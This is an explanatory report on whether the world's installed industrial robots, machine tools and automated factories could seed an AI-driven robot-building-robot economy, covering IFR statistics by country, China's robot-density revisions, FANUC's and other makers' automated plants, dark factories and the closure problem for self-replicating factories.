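# Installed industrial robots and factory automation as the starting point of a robot-building-robot economy

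## What is a physical takeoff, and what would it start from?

A physical takeoff is rapid, compounding growth of physical production once machines can do the work of building more machines. Production now needs people at almost every stage, from mining ore to wiring up a finished machine, which limits growth because people can't be manufactured. An artificial intelligence (AI) able to run robots through all of that work would remove the limit. Robots and factories could then build more robots and factories, which could build still more. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses its title as the name for this process. Davidson and Hadshar call their text a rough research note, so its numbers are best read as rough estimates.

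A physical takeoff would start from whatever industry existed at the time. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, reported in *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) that factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025. China alone had about 2 million in 2024, according to the IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Some researchers expect a country with more robots, machine tools and trained workers to stay years ahead, while others expect whoever has the best AI to catch up quickly.

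### The feedback loop

In a robot-building-robot economy, machines extract and refine materials, and other machines shape them into parts such as castings, gears, motor housings and circuit boards. Robots assemble some of those parts into new robots and others into lathes, presses, furnaces and excavators. Robots and construction machines then put up a building, install the new equipment in it and connect it to power. The new factory starts making parts, and the next round begins with more machines. If 100 machines can add 100 in a year, after allowing for wear, 200 can add 200 the next year.

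Davidson and Hadshar expect a set of factories whose machines can collectively reproduce themselves, so no single robot needs to copy itself. Many of the early machines might be humanoids, since most existing equipment suits a human operator. Humanoids would probably be replaced later because other designs are more efficient.

Parts of this loop already exist, since lathes have long made parts for lathes and robot arms help build robot arms. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, explains that growth stays slow because an extra factory is of little use without workers to staff it. He notes that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most reinvestment only replaces worn-out equipment. His argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do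 people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. With AGI controlling robots, industry could make its own workers and put far more of its output into expansion. Estimates of such an economy's doubling time range from about one year to a few years.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives a constant growth rate. If the robots also improve robot technology, growth becomes superexponential, meaning that the rate rises as the economy gets larger and each doubling takes less time than the last. Scarce raw materials could slow growth, since each extra tonne may take more work to extract. Davidson and colleagues respond that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. That record comes from economies growing by a few per cent a year, so it is weaker evidence for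 an economy that doubles in one year.

### Why machines multiply more slowly than software

The idea of a physical takeoff grew out of the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and he gave the result that name. Today the term usually refers to a software loop in which AI writes better AI, which then writes better AI.

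Software can scale up much faster than hardware, because anyone with enough computers can run millions of copies of a finished program at once. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, training a new leading model took about three months, whereas building a new chip factory took years. Robots are like chips in this respect. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) stress that workers in factories must make every robot from physical components, so production would lag behind even a sudden leap in robot skill. They estimate that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

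Davidson and Hadshar divide the physical takeoff into three stages:

- In the stage of AI-directed human labour, people still do the manual work, but AI watches through cameras and microphones and guides them in real time.
- In the stage of fully autonomous robot factories, robots and other machines take over the manual work, including the work of making more robots.
- In the stage of nanotechnology, machines on a very small scale build a wide range of structures, and do so faster because small objects take less time to make.

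They expect all this to start after the software loop because physical work is harder to automate. It involves a wider range of tasks than AI research, faces real-world frictions, and leaves much less data to learn from than office work, which produces documents and meeting notes. Binder sees less of a gap, arguing that an AI that could do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate a robot. He cites the use of remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s as evidence that machines under competent control can do skilled work. If he is right, the main cause of delay would be a shortage of machines for the AI to operate, which would make the starting stock more important.

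Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons for the slower pace. The first is that robots improve more slowly than AI. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while the doubling time for robots is perhaps one to four years. The range for robots comes from Goldman Sachs's cost figures, which include a recent fall of 40 per cent a year and earlier forecasts of 15 to 20 per cent. At the fast end of that range, robots would be improving about as quickly as AI. The second reason, that building things takes time, is stronger. Even with a perfect design, it would take years to produce millions of humanoids.

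### Robots, lines and machine tools

*World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), follows the international standard in defining an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes. The classic example is an arm that welds car bodies. It follows a program without a human operating it, and engineers can change its movements without rebuilding it. They can also adapt it to another job, for instance by replacing the welding gun with a gripper. The gun and the gripper do not count as part of the robot. An arm that an operator steers by joystick does not count as an industrial robot, and humanoids and robot vacuum cleaners belong in separate statistics.

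An automated line is a series of machines that pass a workpiece from one to the next with little or no human handling. In an engine plant, for example, one station may mill the faces of a rough metal block and another may drill its bolt holes. As IEEE's *Industrial robots* explains, a single-purpose transfer machine like this is not a robot, because it can't be reprogrammed for a different task. The IFR's robot count also generally excludes equipment that belongs to one particular machine, such as a loader controlled by the lathe it feeds, and dedicated machinery for placing components on circuit boards. An electronics plant can therefore run with few people and still add little to the count.

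Machine tools, such as lathes, mills and grinders, are powered machines that shape metal parts. A grinder might finish the teeth of a gear for a robot's elbow, for example. Machine tools are especially important to a physical takeoff because they make the parts of other machines, including other machine tools. Both robots and machine tools are capital goods, which the United Nations, in its thesaurus entry *Capital goods*, defines as goods used to produce other goods. Whether something is a capital good depends on how it is used. An oven is a capital good in a bakery but a consumer good in a family kitchen.

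The reducer, a precision gearbox that sits between a robot's motor and a joint, comes up throughout the debate. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière report that a humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, at the hips, knees, shoulders, wrists and elsewhere.

Installations are the new robots that start work in a given year, and the installed base, or operational stock, is the number at work on a given date. For 2025, the IFR reports more than 600,000 installations and an installed base of 5 million. Japan reports its own stock, but the IFR estimates every other country's by adding up twelve years of installations, assuming that each robot leaves service after twelve years. A robot that started work in 2013 is therefore left out of the 2025 figure even if it still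 works. Müller mentions a study from 2000 that suggested an average life closer to fifteen years, but also cheap new models that may last less than five, so the true stock could be larger or smaller than the published figure.

The doubling time of a stock growing at a steady rate is about 0.69 divided by that rate. The world's installed base of industrial robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025, and at that pace it would double in about eight years. China's installed base doubled in three years, between 2021 and 2024.

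### What "initial conditions" means

The initial conditions of compounding growth are the quantities present at the start. Suppose two countries each double their stock of machines every year, and Country A starts with 100 machines and Country B with 400.

| Years from the start | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
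| 3 | 800 | 3,200 | 2,400 |

Country B always has four times as many machines as country A, and the absolute gap keeps growing. But A reaches B's starting point after two years, so B's advantage amounts to a two-year lead. Binder makes the same calculation in reverse when he writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

The result depends on equal growth rates. If Country A could double its machines every six months while B still needed a year, both would have 1,600 after two years, and A would then pull ahead. Much of the argument over robots and AI is about whether a country with better AI could sustain such a difference in growth rates, and for how long.

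The table also treats all machines as alike, but real machines differ. If Country B's 400 machines mostly fill bottles and Country A's 100 are machine tools, A may be better placed. Binder's more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) models this problem for the United States, sector by sector. The American economy makes many consumer goods and services but too little machinery and raw metal for the fastest growth. No sector can produce more than its existing plant allows, so the economy has to spend its first years enlarging the industries that supply capital goods.

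Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to switch to making robots, which would postpone the need for new buildings. In Binder's model, taking apart surplus capital and reusing it brings the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. Much of the surplus is housing, which is no help in building factories, and most other capital is already used to make things that people need. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a converted car plant could raise robot output quickly while adding very little to the supply of electricity, which is Binder's main measure.

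### What a count of robots may stand for

Commentators who compare countries by their robots often treat the number as a measure of general industrial strength. It may represent four different things, which are worth separating because a country can have plenty of one and little of another.

A physical takeoff would start partly from the industrial robots already installed. Binder observes that industrial arms have had more precision and force than a human arm for over half a century, but they lacked sight and judgement, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great cost. AI that supplied sight and judgement could let an existing arm do far more jobs than it does today. But an arm cannot cut a gear or cast a housing on its own, so how much 5 million arms could contribute to a physical takeoff depends on the equipment around them.

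That equipment includes the machines that make other machines, especially machine tools, but also foundries, presses and moulds. A system of machines building machines cannot sustain itself without this equipment, and Binder expects machine tools to be in short supply at the start. The IFR's count leaves this equipment out. It also assigns each robot to the country where it is installed, not the one where it was made, so a country that imports all its robots can rank high without being able to build one.

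A robot factory buys most of the parts it assembles, so the scarcest part limits its output. Denain and Rivière compared world production of each component with the needs of a much larger robot industry. They found that cameras, bearings and batteries were abundant, while reducers came closest to being a real limit. The location of suppliers also matters. In China, parts makers, robot assemblers and their customers are often in the same manufacturing clusters, and Denain and Rivière think this lets them improve designs much faster than Japanese firms whose partners are far apart.

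The last of the four is people who know how to make all this work. Many robots reach their users through system integrators, firms that combine robots with conveyors, machine tools and other equipment into a working installation. Factories also need toolmakers, maintenance technicians and process engineers who get new lines running. Denain and Rivière think that most jobs in a robot factory don't require very advanced skills and that workers could be trained while the factory is being built. This applies better to assembly staff than to the smaller group who install and test precision equipment. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, manual workers are indispensable because AI can direct manual work only if there are people to do it. An experienced engineer's knowledge is easier to replace, because an AI might learn it well before anyone could build another reducer plant.

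## How many industrial robots are there, and where are they?

Factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 354,000 of them (59 per cent) in China. Every other country installed fewer than 40,000. The exact world total comes from Popa (2026), *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, and the national figures come from the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026).

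The latest public figures for robot stocks by country are a year older. *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025) gives the stocks of China and Japan at the end of 2024, and *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (IFR, 2025) gives the U.S. figure. *Foreword* (Scheuter, 2025) lists only percentage shares for South Korea and Germany, so their stocks in the table are approximate.

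| | Installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | At work, end of 2024 | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 2,027,190 | 43% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 393,700 | 8% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 450,530 | 10% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | about 390,000 | 8% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% | about 280,000 | 6% |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 4,663,698 | 100% |

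Annual robot installations rose by about 61,000 worldwide in 2025, and China accounted for about 59,000 of that increase. Installations in the rest of the world rose only from 247,000 to 249,000, as falls in Japan and in the European Union, where installations dropped by 11 per cent, offset gains in the United States, India and Brazil. The United States passed Japan to become the second-largest market, but it installed only about a ninth as many robots as China.

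### Who buys the robots, and how many more the IFR expects

The electrical and electronics industry was China's biggest buyer of industrial robots in 2025, with 96,400, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The car industry installed 78,900, up 38 per cent from the year before, and the metal and machinery industry installed 78,700, up 44 per cent. Together the three industries accounted for 72 per cent of the total.

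The metal and machinery figure matters most for a physical takeoff, because this group includes the firms that make industrial machinery. In the United States, the same group installed about 3,000 robots in 2025, according to preliminary figures in The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). Car makers installed 13,500 of the 38,000 US robots in that count. On these numbers, China installed about 26 times as many robots in metal and machinery as the United States, a much wider lead than it had overall. The comparison is rough because suppliers don't always report who their customer is, and Müller has no customer industry for 14 per cent of the robots installed worldwide in 2024.

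Installations in the smaller categories vary too much from year to year to support conclusions about trends. In *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a study for the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) identified food and textiles as China's fastest-growing robot users. Installations had risen by 86 per cent in food and 29 per cent in textiles in 2024. In 2025, Popa reports, they fell by 37 per cent in food and 92 per cent in textiles.

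The IFR expects world installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7.5 per cent a year from the 2025 level, and at that rate annual installations would take more than nine years to double. For China it expects growth of 5 to 10 per cent a year. Its last forecast was too low. Müller had expected 575,000 robots worldwide in 2025 and thought growth of around 10 per cent achievable in China, where installations then grew by 20 per cent. But even if the new forecast is off by a factor of two, an industry selling to ordinary customers would grow far more slowly than the literature on physical takeoff envisages, with its doubling times of one to a few years.

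### China's share of the stock

China bought 59 per cent of new robots in 2025 but had 43 per cent of the stock of robots in use in 2024. Its share of the stock is lower because the stock includes robots installed over twelve years, and China bought far fewer at the start of that period than at the end. If it keeps buying nearly three-fifths of new robots, its share of the stock will rise slowly towards that level.

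China probably had around 2.3 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, or some 46 per cent of the world's 5 million. It had 2.03 million a year earlier and installed 354,000 more, which makes 2.38 million before subtracting those that reached the twelve-year limit. There cannot be many of those, since the world totals imply only about 180,000 retirements across all countries. The same method gives the United States about 410,000 robots. China's stock would then have been between five and six times as large as the US stock, compared with about five times at the end of 2024.

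The United States and China also differ in how many of their new robots add to the stock rather than replace old ones. American factories installed 34,200 robots in 2024, but the American stock grew by only 3 per cent, or about 11,000 robots. Roughly two-thirds of the new robots replaced old ones that the IFR assumed had stopped working. China installed 295,000 robots and its stock grew by about 270,000, measured from the 2023 figure of 1.76 million that *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a Substack post by ameliakmichael, takes from the IFR. China therefore added more than twenty times as many robots to its stock as the United States did. Part of that advantage is temporary, because the large numbers of robots that China installed in the early 2020s will reach the end of their assumed lives in the mid-2030s, and China will then have to buy many robots just to keep its stock from shrinking.

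The estimated size of the stock depends heavily on the assumption that robots last twelve years. Müller's installation figures for 2020 to 2024 add up to about 2.5 million, so if robots lasted only five years, the world would have had little more than half the published number at the end of 2024. The assumption affects regional shares much less. Asia held 71 per cent of the published stock, and would have held about 74 per cent with a five-year life.

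This holds only if robots last equally long everywhere. If cheap Chinese models wear out sooner than German or Japanese ones, the published figures overstate China's stock. The error can't be very large yet, because China's robots are young. Its stock passed one million only in 2021, so more than half of the robots it had at the end of 2024 were at most four years old.

### What a count of units leaves out

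Robot counts do not distinguish between robots by strength or precision. An arm that lifts car bodies and a small arm that puts screws into telephones each count as one robot, as do a machine that repeats a movement to within a few hundredths of a millimetre and a much less precise one that stacks boxes. A country with a large electronics industry, which handles small and light things, may therefore have many robots but little lifting capacity.

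Counting robots by value would correct for some of this, and the IFR calculates market values and average unit prices for the five biggest markets, according to its *Sources and methods* (2025). But Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. Two identical arms, one made in each country, would then probably have different prices, and a comparison by value would give the Chinese one less weight.

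Idle robots are harder to account for. Outside Japan, the figures include a robot for twelve years even if its factory closes, and they count a robot that works three shifts a day the same as one that works a few hours a week. No one knows how many of China's 2 million robots are idle. Idle robots would still have some value in a physical takeoff, since better AI might find work for them, but they make the stock a poor guide to what robots produce today.

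There is also some reason to doubt the Chinese numbers. Several Chinese cities pay part of the price when a firm buys a locally made robot; Guangzhou began covering 20 per cent in 2014. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that this gives firms an incentive to exaggerate their purchases, and robot start-ups an incentive to exaggerate their sales. The IFR gets its data from suppliers and national robot associations, not from buyers, which should protect its figures from exaggerated purchases but not from exaggerated sales. However, foreign companies, which have less to gain from Chinese subsidies, supplied about 159,000 of the robots that China installed in 2025, four times the American total. False reporting is therefore very unlikely to explain China's lead, though it could affect the size of that lead.

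### Robot density, and why the figures for China conflict

Robot density is the number of industrial robots working for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, which makes it possible to compare countries of different sizes. South Korea led in 2025 with 1,066, ahead of Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469, while the world average was 152, according to the IFR (2026). Singapore ranks second with fairly few robots because it has a small number of factory workers.

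The IFR has published robot densities for China that cannot all be right. Its *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) gave 322 for 2021, above the United States for the first time. Two years later, the IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* ranked China third in the world. Scheuter gave 567 for 2024, but in April 2026 the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave 166 for the same year, which ranked China 22nd and well below the United States at 307.

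The number of robots hardly changed between the two figures for 2024. What changed was the number of workers, which anyone can recover by dividing the stock by the density:

| Published | Year measured | China's robots per 10,000 workers | Implied number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2023 | 470 | 37 million |
| September 2025 | 2024 | 567 | 36 million |
| April 2026 | 2024 | 166 | 122 million |
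| November 2026 | 2025 | 193 | about 120 million |

Ameliakmichael did this division before the revision and looked for the source of the 37 million. The closest match was 35.8 million, the number of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units" in 2023, according to China's statistical yearbook. That category dates from the planned economy and leaves out private and rural companies, which now employ most of China's factory workers. China's economic census for 2023 counted 105 million manufacturing employees across all kinds of employer, and another 18 million self-employed people.

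With the 105 million, ameliakmichael calculated a density of 167 for 2023 and later called the IFR's 166 very similar. The two figures agree partly by luck, because the IFR's is for 2024, when China had about 15 per cent more robots, and it implies a workforce of 122 million, which is close to the census total with the self-employed included. Leaving them out would give about 193 for 2024. China's density is far below that of the United States whether or not the self-employed are counted.

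The IFR attributes its revision to updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y*, a report on the November 2026 figures in the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas, names the economic census as the source. In those figures, China ranks 19th with a density of 193, and the United States ranks eighth with 323. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) gives the same numbers and adds that China's density has risen by 147 per cent since 2020, against about 24 per cent in North America. That puts China at about 78 in 2020. On a consistent count, China never overtook the United States in density, though many reports still say it did.

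The old figures are not useful because they divide all of China's robots, including those in private companies, by a workforce that mostly excludes private companies. The new figures are a fair average, but they cover very different workplaces, from highly automated car plants to village workshops with no robots. Year-to-year changes in the new series also need some care. South Korea's figure fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a single year, although the country installed about as many robots as usual. A change in the data seems a likelier cause than the loss of an eighth of its robots.

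The stock of robots matters more than their density for the starting point of a physical takeoff, because 2 million robots can do the same work whether 36 million or 122 million people are employed around them. Density is more useful for measuring how much work machines have yet to take over. With its present workforce, China would need about 5.7 million robots to match Germany's density, which is more than the whole world has now. Although China has a very large stock of robots, its low density leaves it with a large market for more robots and a very large number of people who know factory work.

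### Who makes China's robots

Chinese manufacturers supplied 30 per cent of the robots installed in China in 2020 and 57 per cent in 2024, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In 2025 their share fell to 55 per cent. Their sales in China rose by 15 per cent to a record 195,000 robots, but foreign suppliers' sales there grew by 27 per cent.

In 2024 Chinese firms supplied 85 per cent of the robots in metal and machinery, 59 per cent in electronics and reportedly all of those in textiles. They supplied only 31 per cent in the car industry, where Japanese and European makers have been established for decades. The boom in car plants and the slump in textiles in 2025 therefore both favoured foreign brands. However, metal and machinery, where Chinese makers are strong, grew fastest of the three largest industries, so the mix of customers probably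 doesn't explain the whole dip in the Chinese share. Foreign suppliers may also have regained some share within industries.

Grant-Chapman and colleagues think the pattern may be a sign that Chinese firms are finding new markets before their rivals do. A less flattering explanation is that Chinese firms win most easily where customers need less precision and care more about price. Sales abroad would help show which explanation is right, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues call competitiveness in global markets the true test.

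The home share is also an imperfect measure of what China can build. It classifies robots by the supplier's nationality, and some foreign-owned companies make their robots in China, so the proportion built inside the country is probably higher than 55 per cent. But a Chinese supplier's robots may contain imported parts, such as reducers.

### What the 15th Five-Year Plan wants from robotics

China's government has promoted robots for more than a decade. It made robotics one of ten priority technologies in its Made in China 2025 programme, then issued a five-year plan for the robot industry in 2021 and a "Robot+" plan for wider use in 2023. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a Reuters report that support came to more than $20 billion within a few months around the start of 2025, counting tax credits, grants, loans and venture funds with state backing. They consider commercial causes arguably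 more important, above all the size of Chinese manufacturing.

According to the IFR, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, places robotics at the centre of the industrial system and directs AI research towards physical uses. It favours advanced robots that work with AI, whereas earlier policy promoted conventional automation. It also stresses technological self-reliance and the modernisation of older industries. Thousands of regional and sectoral plans now have to follow this framework, so much of its effect on spending and robot numbers will depend on provinces and cities.

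The plan puts the commercialisation of humanoids towards the end of the period. The IFR, whose members include makers of conventional robots, expects no mass use of humanoids in factories in the near or medium term. Grant-Chapman and colleagues estimate that 16,000 humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025, most of them by Chinese firms. That is less than 3 per cent of the number of industrial robots installed that year. The IFR expects AI to spread widely through conventional industrial robots sooner, over the next five to ten years. If that happens, the robots China has already installed would be among the first to benefit.

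## How far do robots already build robots?

Some of the world's 5 million industrial robots work in factories that make more robots. The fullest descriptions of such factories come from FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots, machine tools and the electronic controllers that run both. In several of its buildings, machines make and test parts for long periods with nobody present. But people still do some assembly and look after the machines, and FANUC appears to buy some of the hardest parts to make.

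### Inside FANUC's factories

The motor that moves a robot's joint starts in a die-casting shop, where machines force molten metal into moulds. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots do the casting, unload the parts, bend them and remove the rough edges. Shafts and flanges come from another building, which FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes as automatic from material supply to shipping. An automatic warehouse sends raw pieces to groups of lathes and grinders, and robots load and unload the machines.

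The arm's parts are machined in a factory that can run without staff at night and at weekends. Robots then wash, mask and paint the parts. Elsewhere, robots do much of the work of assembling motors and all the work of building servo amplifiers, which supply the motors with a controlled current.

FANUC gives less detail about how the parts become a robot. It says that finished arms travel automatically to a test area, run there continuously and pass an inspection before they leave. It does not say whether people or robots fit the motors and gearboxes into the arm and thread the cables through its joints. For other products, FANUC shows people working with collaborative robots, which are safe enough to share a workspace with them. Together they build the spindles of its small machining centres and assemble the heavy parts of its wire-cutting machines. Both products are machine tools, so people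 still help to make the machines that a physical takeoff would most need to multiply.

In *Leading by example* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2021), the president of FANUC Europe said the company's production was "almost completely automated and robotised". But when FANUC announced its 750,000th robot, it wrote of fully automated factories. The president's wording better fits the company's other descriptions of its factories.

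Around that time, FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month and could make 11,000, according to the IFR. FANUC gives no staff numbers for its individual factories. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes an open day at the headquarters site, where more than 2,700 robots worked in 20 factories. In one arena-sized hall, visitors saw a single worker, who seemed to be cleaning or lubricating machines.

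Even if FANUC had twice as many robots at work by the time it built its 750,000th, it was making that many new arms every few weeks. A shortage of arms therefore did not limit production. The unused capacity suggests that the limit at the time was the number of customers. In a physical takeoff, it would more likely be machine tools, bought-in parts or staff.

### Other robot makers

The Swiss engineering group ABB opened a $150 million robot factory in Shanghai in December 2022. According to ABB, mobile robots carry parts to separate production cells, where other robots drive screws, assemble parts and handle materials. ABB calls the plant fully automated but also describes people sharing tasks with the robots. It mentions no casting, machining or motor-making, so this seems to be mainly an assembly plant. ABB gives no figures for the plant's output or staff.

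KUKA, a German robot maker controlled by the Chinese appliance company Midea, also uses robots to build robots at a plant in Guangdong. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* puts the pace at one robot every half hour, or about 17,500 a year if the line never stopped. A KUKA director hoped to reach one a minute, or about 525,000 a year on the same basis. That is nearly as many industrial robots as the whole world installed in 2025, so it can hardly be a sales forecast. A fast line can also employ many people, as in ordinary car plants, which finish about a car a minute with thousands of workers.

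Humanoids contribute even less to making robots. UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker with a plant in the southern city of Liuzhou (China Daily, *China's next-gen factories set to redefine manufacturing landscape*, 2025), sold just over 1,000 humanoids in 2025. FANUC's factories could make that many robot arms in about four days. For *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Ready* (2026), Rui visited Liuzhou and saw UBTech's robots being trained in a local car factory. People had to demonstrate each task for 200 to 300 hours, and many of the recorded movements were unusable. Grant-Chapman and colleagues add that many of the uses humanoid makers advertise need a person to pilot the robot remotely.

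### What runs in the dark

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory is automated enough to run without people, and so without lighting. The term often describes what a plant could do, not necessarily how it normally runs. Grant-Chapman and colleagues write that a Chang'an car plant in Chongqing, with over 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles, can "theoretically" operate without human labour.

FANUC claims to run unmanned on nights and weekends, which implies runs of up to about 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. An article in the trade publication Industrial Automation India gives a figure of up to 30 days, but FANUC's own factory descriptions do not include it. The article also lists preventive maintenance, programming and supervision as work that people still do.

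A machine-tool maker in Shenyang has converted three workshops into dark factories. 武 and 洪 (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describe one of them at ten in the evening. Driverless carts bring workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms clamp them in place. Previously one person looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand. A section head credits the new line with a 50 per cent gain in efficiency. If he meant output per worker, that is a modest gain for a workshop that has lost nearly all its operators, but he may have meant output per machine.

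Spegele reports in *Here's how robots and AI are already reshaping the Chinese economy* that AI at a dark factory at Baosteel's Shanghai works reduced human intervention from once every three minutes to once every 30. The figure comes from a deputy director of the site, not from an outside measurement. If it is right, people still step in 48 times a day, down from 480. Spegele also cites a state media description of three operators watching dozens of screens.

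Mysteel's *Baowu* describes a 2021 tour of the works' C008 line, which coats up to 850,000 tonnes of steel a year with zinc. The visitors met no workers on the floor. In the control centre they found ten, four watching screens and six using buttons to operate cranes and other equipment remotely. Much of the work had therefore moved to the control centre without becoming fully automatic. In 2020 China Daily described two lines at the same works as fully unmanned, but also reported that each needed two or three workers for inspections.

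Workers still go to the machines to fix faults. On 24 February 2023, an operator on an older Baosteel line that paints steel sheet saw on a monitor that a splash guard had come loose. The crew leader went to the machine and reached for the guard without stopping the machine first, and a turning shaft caught his clothes and killed him. Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau's *上海宝山宝钢股份冷轧厂“2·24”机械伤害事故调查报告*, the official investigation, attributes the accident to a breach of the rule that power must be cut before entering. The line was not one of the dark ones, but the accident illustrates how a fault can be detected remotely by camera and still need repair by hand.

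Major repairs need more people, including some from outside. When Baosteel upgraded the gearbox of a Shanghai rolling mill during its annual overhaul, the mill's supplier, SMS group, inspected it for wear and guided the installation on site, according to SteelOrbis' *Baosteel completes gearbox upgrade on SMS Group-supplied hot strip mill* (2025).

*Baosteel's Understaffed Shanghai Plant Runs Full Steam Amid Lockdown* (Chen, 2022) reports that about a third of the staff stayed and slept on site for more than three weeks during the Covid lockdown of 2022. Several workshops still set monthly production records, which suggests that a steelworks can run without many of its staff for a while. However, those who stayed numbered more than 10,000 and worked overtime, and three weeks is too short for postponed maintenance to do much damage.

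The most extreme claims concern consumer electronics. SemiAnalysis writes that a Xiaomi factory produces a phone every second with no human employees. An earlier Xiaomi dark factory in Beijing was less automated. China Daily reported in 2021 that its machines performed most of the more than 200 steps in making a folding phone. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* mentions a company that replaced 90 per cent of its workforce with automated systems.

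Dark factories do best with one product in large volumes. Most robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines that do a single job, according to the Berlin think tank MERICS. Giving them another job often means changing the grippers, fixtures and feeders around them. In workshops where one line could make a variety of products, even at leading companies such as the battery maker CATL, Rui found that the flexibility often came from workers. Factories in a physical takeoff would have to switch products often, as robot designs improved and shortages moved from one part to another.

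### Closure

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group considered what a factory on the Moon would need in order to build a copy of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposes a remotely controlled, reprogrammable factory that could make many products, including copies of itself that could replicate in turn.

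Such a factory depends on closure, the share of its own parts, materials and work that a production system can supply itself. Qualitative closure is whether the factory can make every kind of part it contains, and quantitative closure is whether it can make enough of each. To prove that a design had full closure, engineers would have to list every part of every machine, down to the screws and washers, and show that the factory could make each one. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a stricter condition that includes all the tools needed to make those parts. It also requires closure in energy and information, so the factory must have its own power and all the instructions for building and running the copy.

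Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 95 per cent of its own parts by mass. To double, it needs another 100 tonnes of machinery. It makes 95 tonnes of this and gets 5 tonnes from outside. To double again, from 200 tonnes, it needs 10 tonnes from outside.

| Doubling | Stock at the start (tonnes) | Made inside (tonnes) | Supplied from outside (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 95 | 5 |
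| 2nd | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| 3rd | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 5th | 1,600 | 1,520 | 80 |
| 10th | 51,200 | 48,640 | 2,560 |

The outside share stays at 5 per cent, but the amount doubles every time. Over ten doublings the total is 5,115 tonnes, about fifty times the weight of the original factory, excluding spare parts for worn machines.

Now suppose that each doubling takes a year and that outside suppliers can deliver at most 80 tonnes a year. The factory can complete its fifth doubling, but after that it can add only 1,600 tonnes a year however large it becomes, so its growth is no longer exponential. Raising closure from 95 to 97.5 per cent would halve the need for outside parts, allowing one more doubling before the limit applied. Raising it to 99 per cent would allow a little over two more. Unless closure is complete, exponential growth can continue only as long as the suppliers' output grows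 at the same rate.

The last few per cent are hard to close partly because a part's mass is a poor measure of how hard it is to make. The chips in a robot's controller weigh very little, but the robot cannot move without them, and making them takes extremely pure materials and some of the most precise machines in existence. If the factory added a chip plant, closure might fall before it rose, because the parts list would grow to include the plant's lenses, vacuum pumps and valves, and the tools for making them.

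Bearings look simpler but raise a similar problem, because the grinders that make them need excellent bearings of their own. The steel must be hard and clean, and a grinder has to shape the rolling surfaces to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. If each generation of grinders were slightly less accurate than the last, the errors would build up until the machines no longer worked, so the factory would also need instruments to measure and correct those errors.

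Designers of self-replicating machines often plan to import such parts at first and call them "vitamins". Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes a scheme by the engineer Alex Ellery in which electronics, sensors and actuators (the motors that move a machine) might initially come from Earth. FANUC is ahead of that scheme in one respect, since it makes its own motors with a great deal of automation. But it lists no factories for chips, bearings or reducers, and no foundry for the large castings of an arm, so it presumably buys these.

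### How much of the loop is closed today

On Earth, the loop of robots building robots only has to close across industry as a whole, not within a single factory. World industry already makes every part of every machine it uses, though a single country may depend on imports. The larger gap is in labor, because people still do the jobs that machines cannot.

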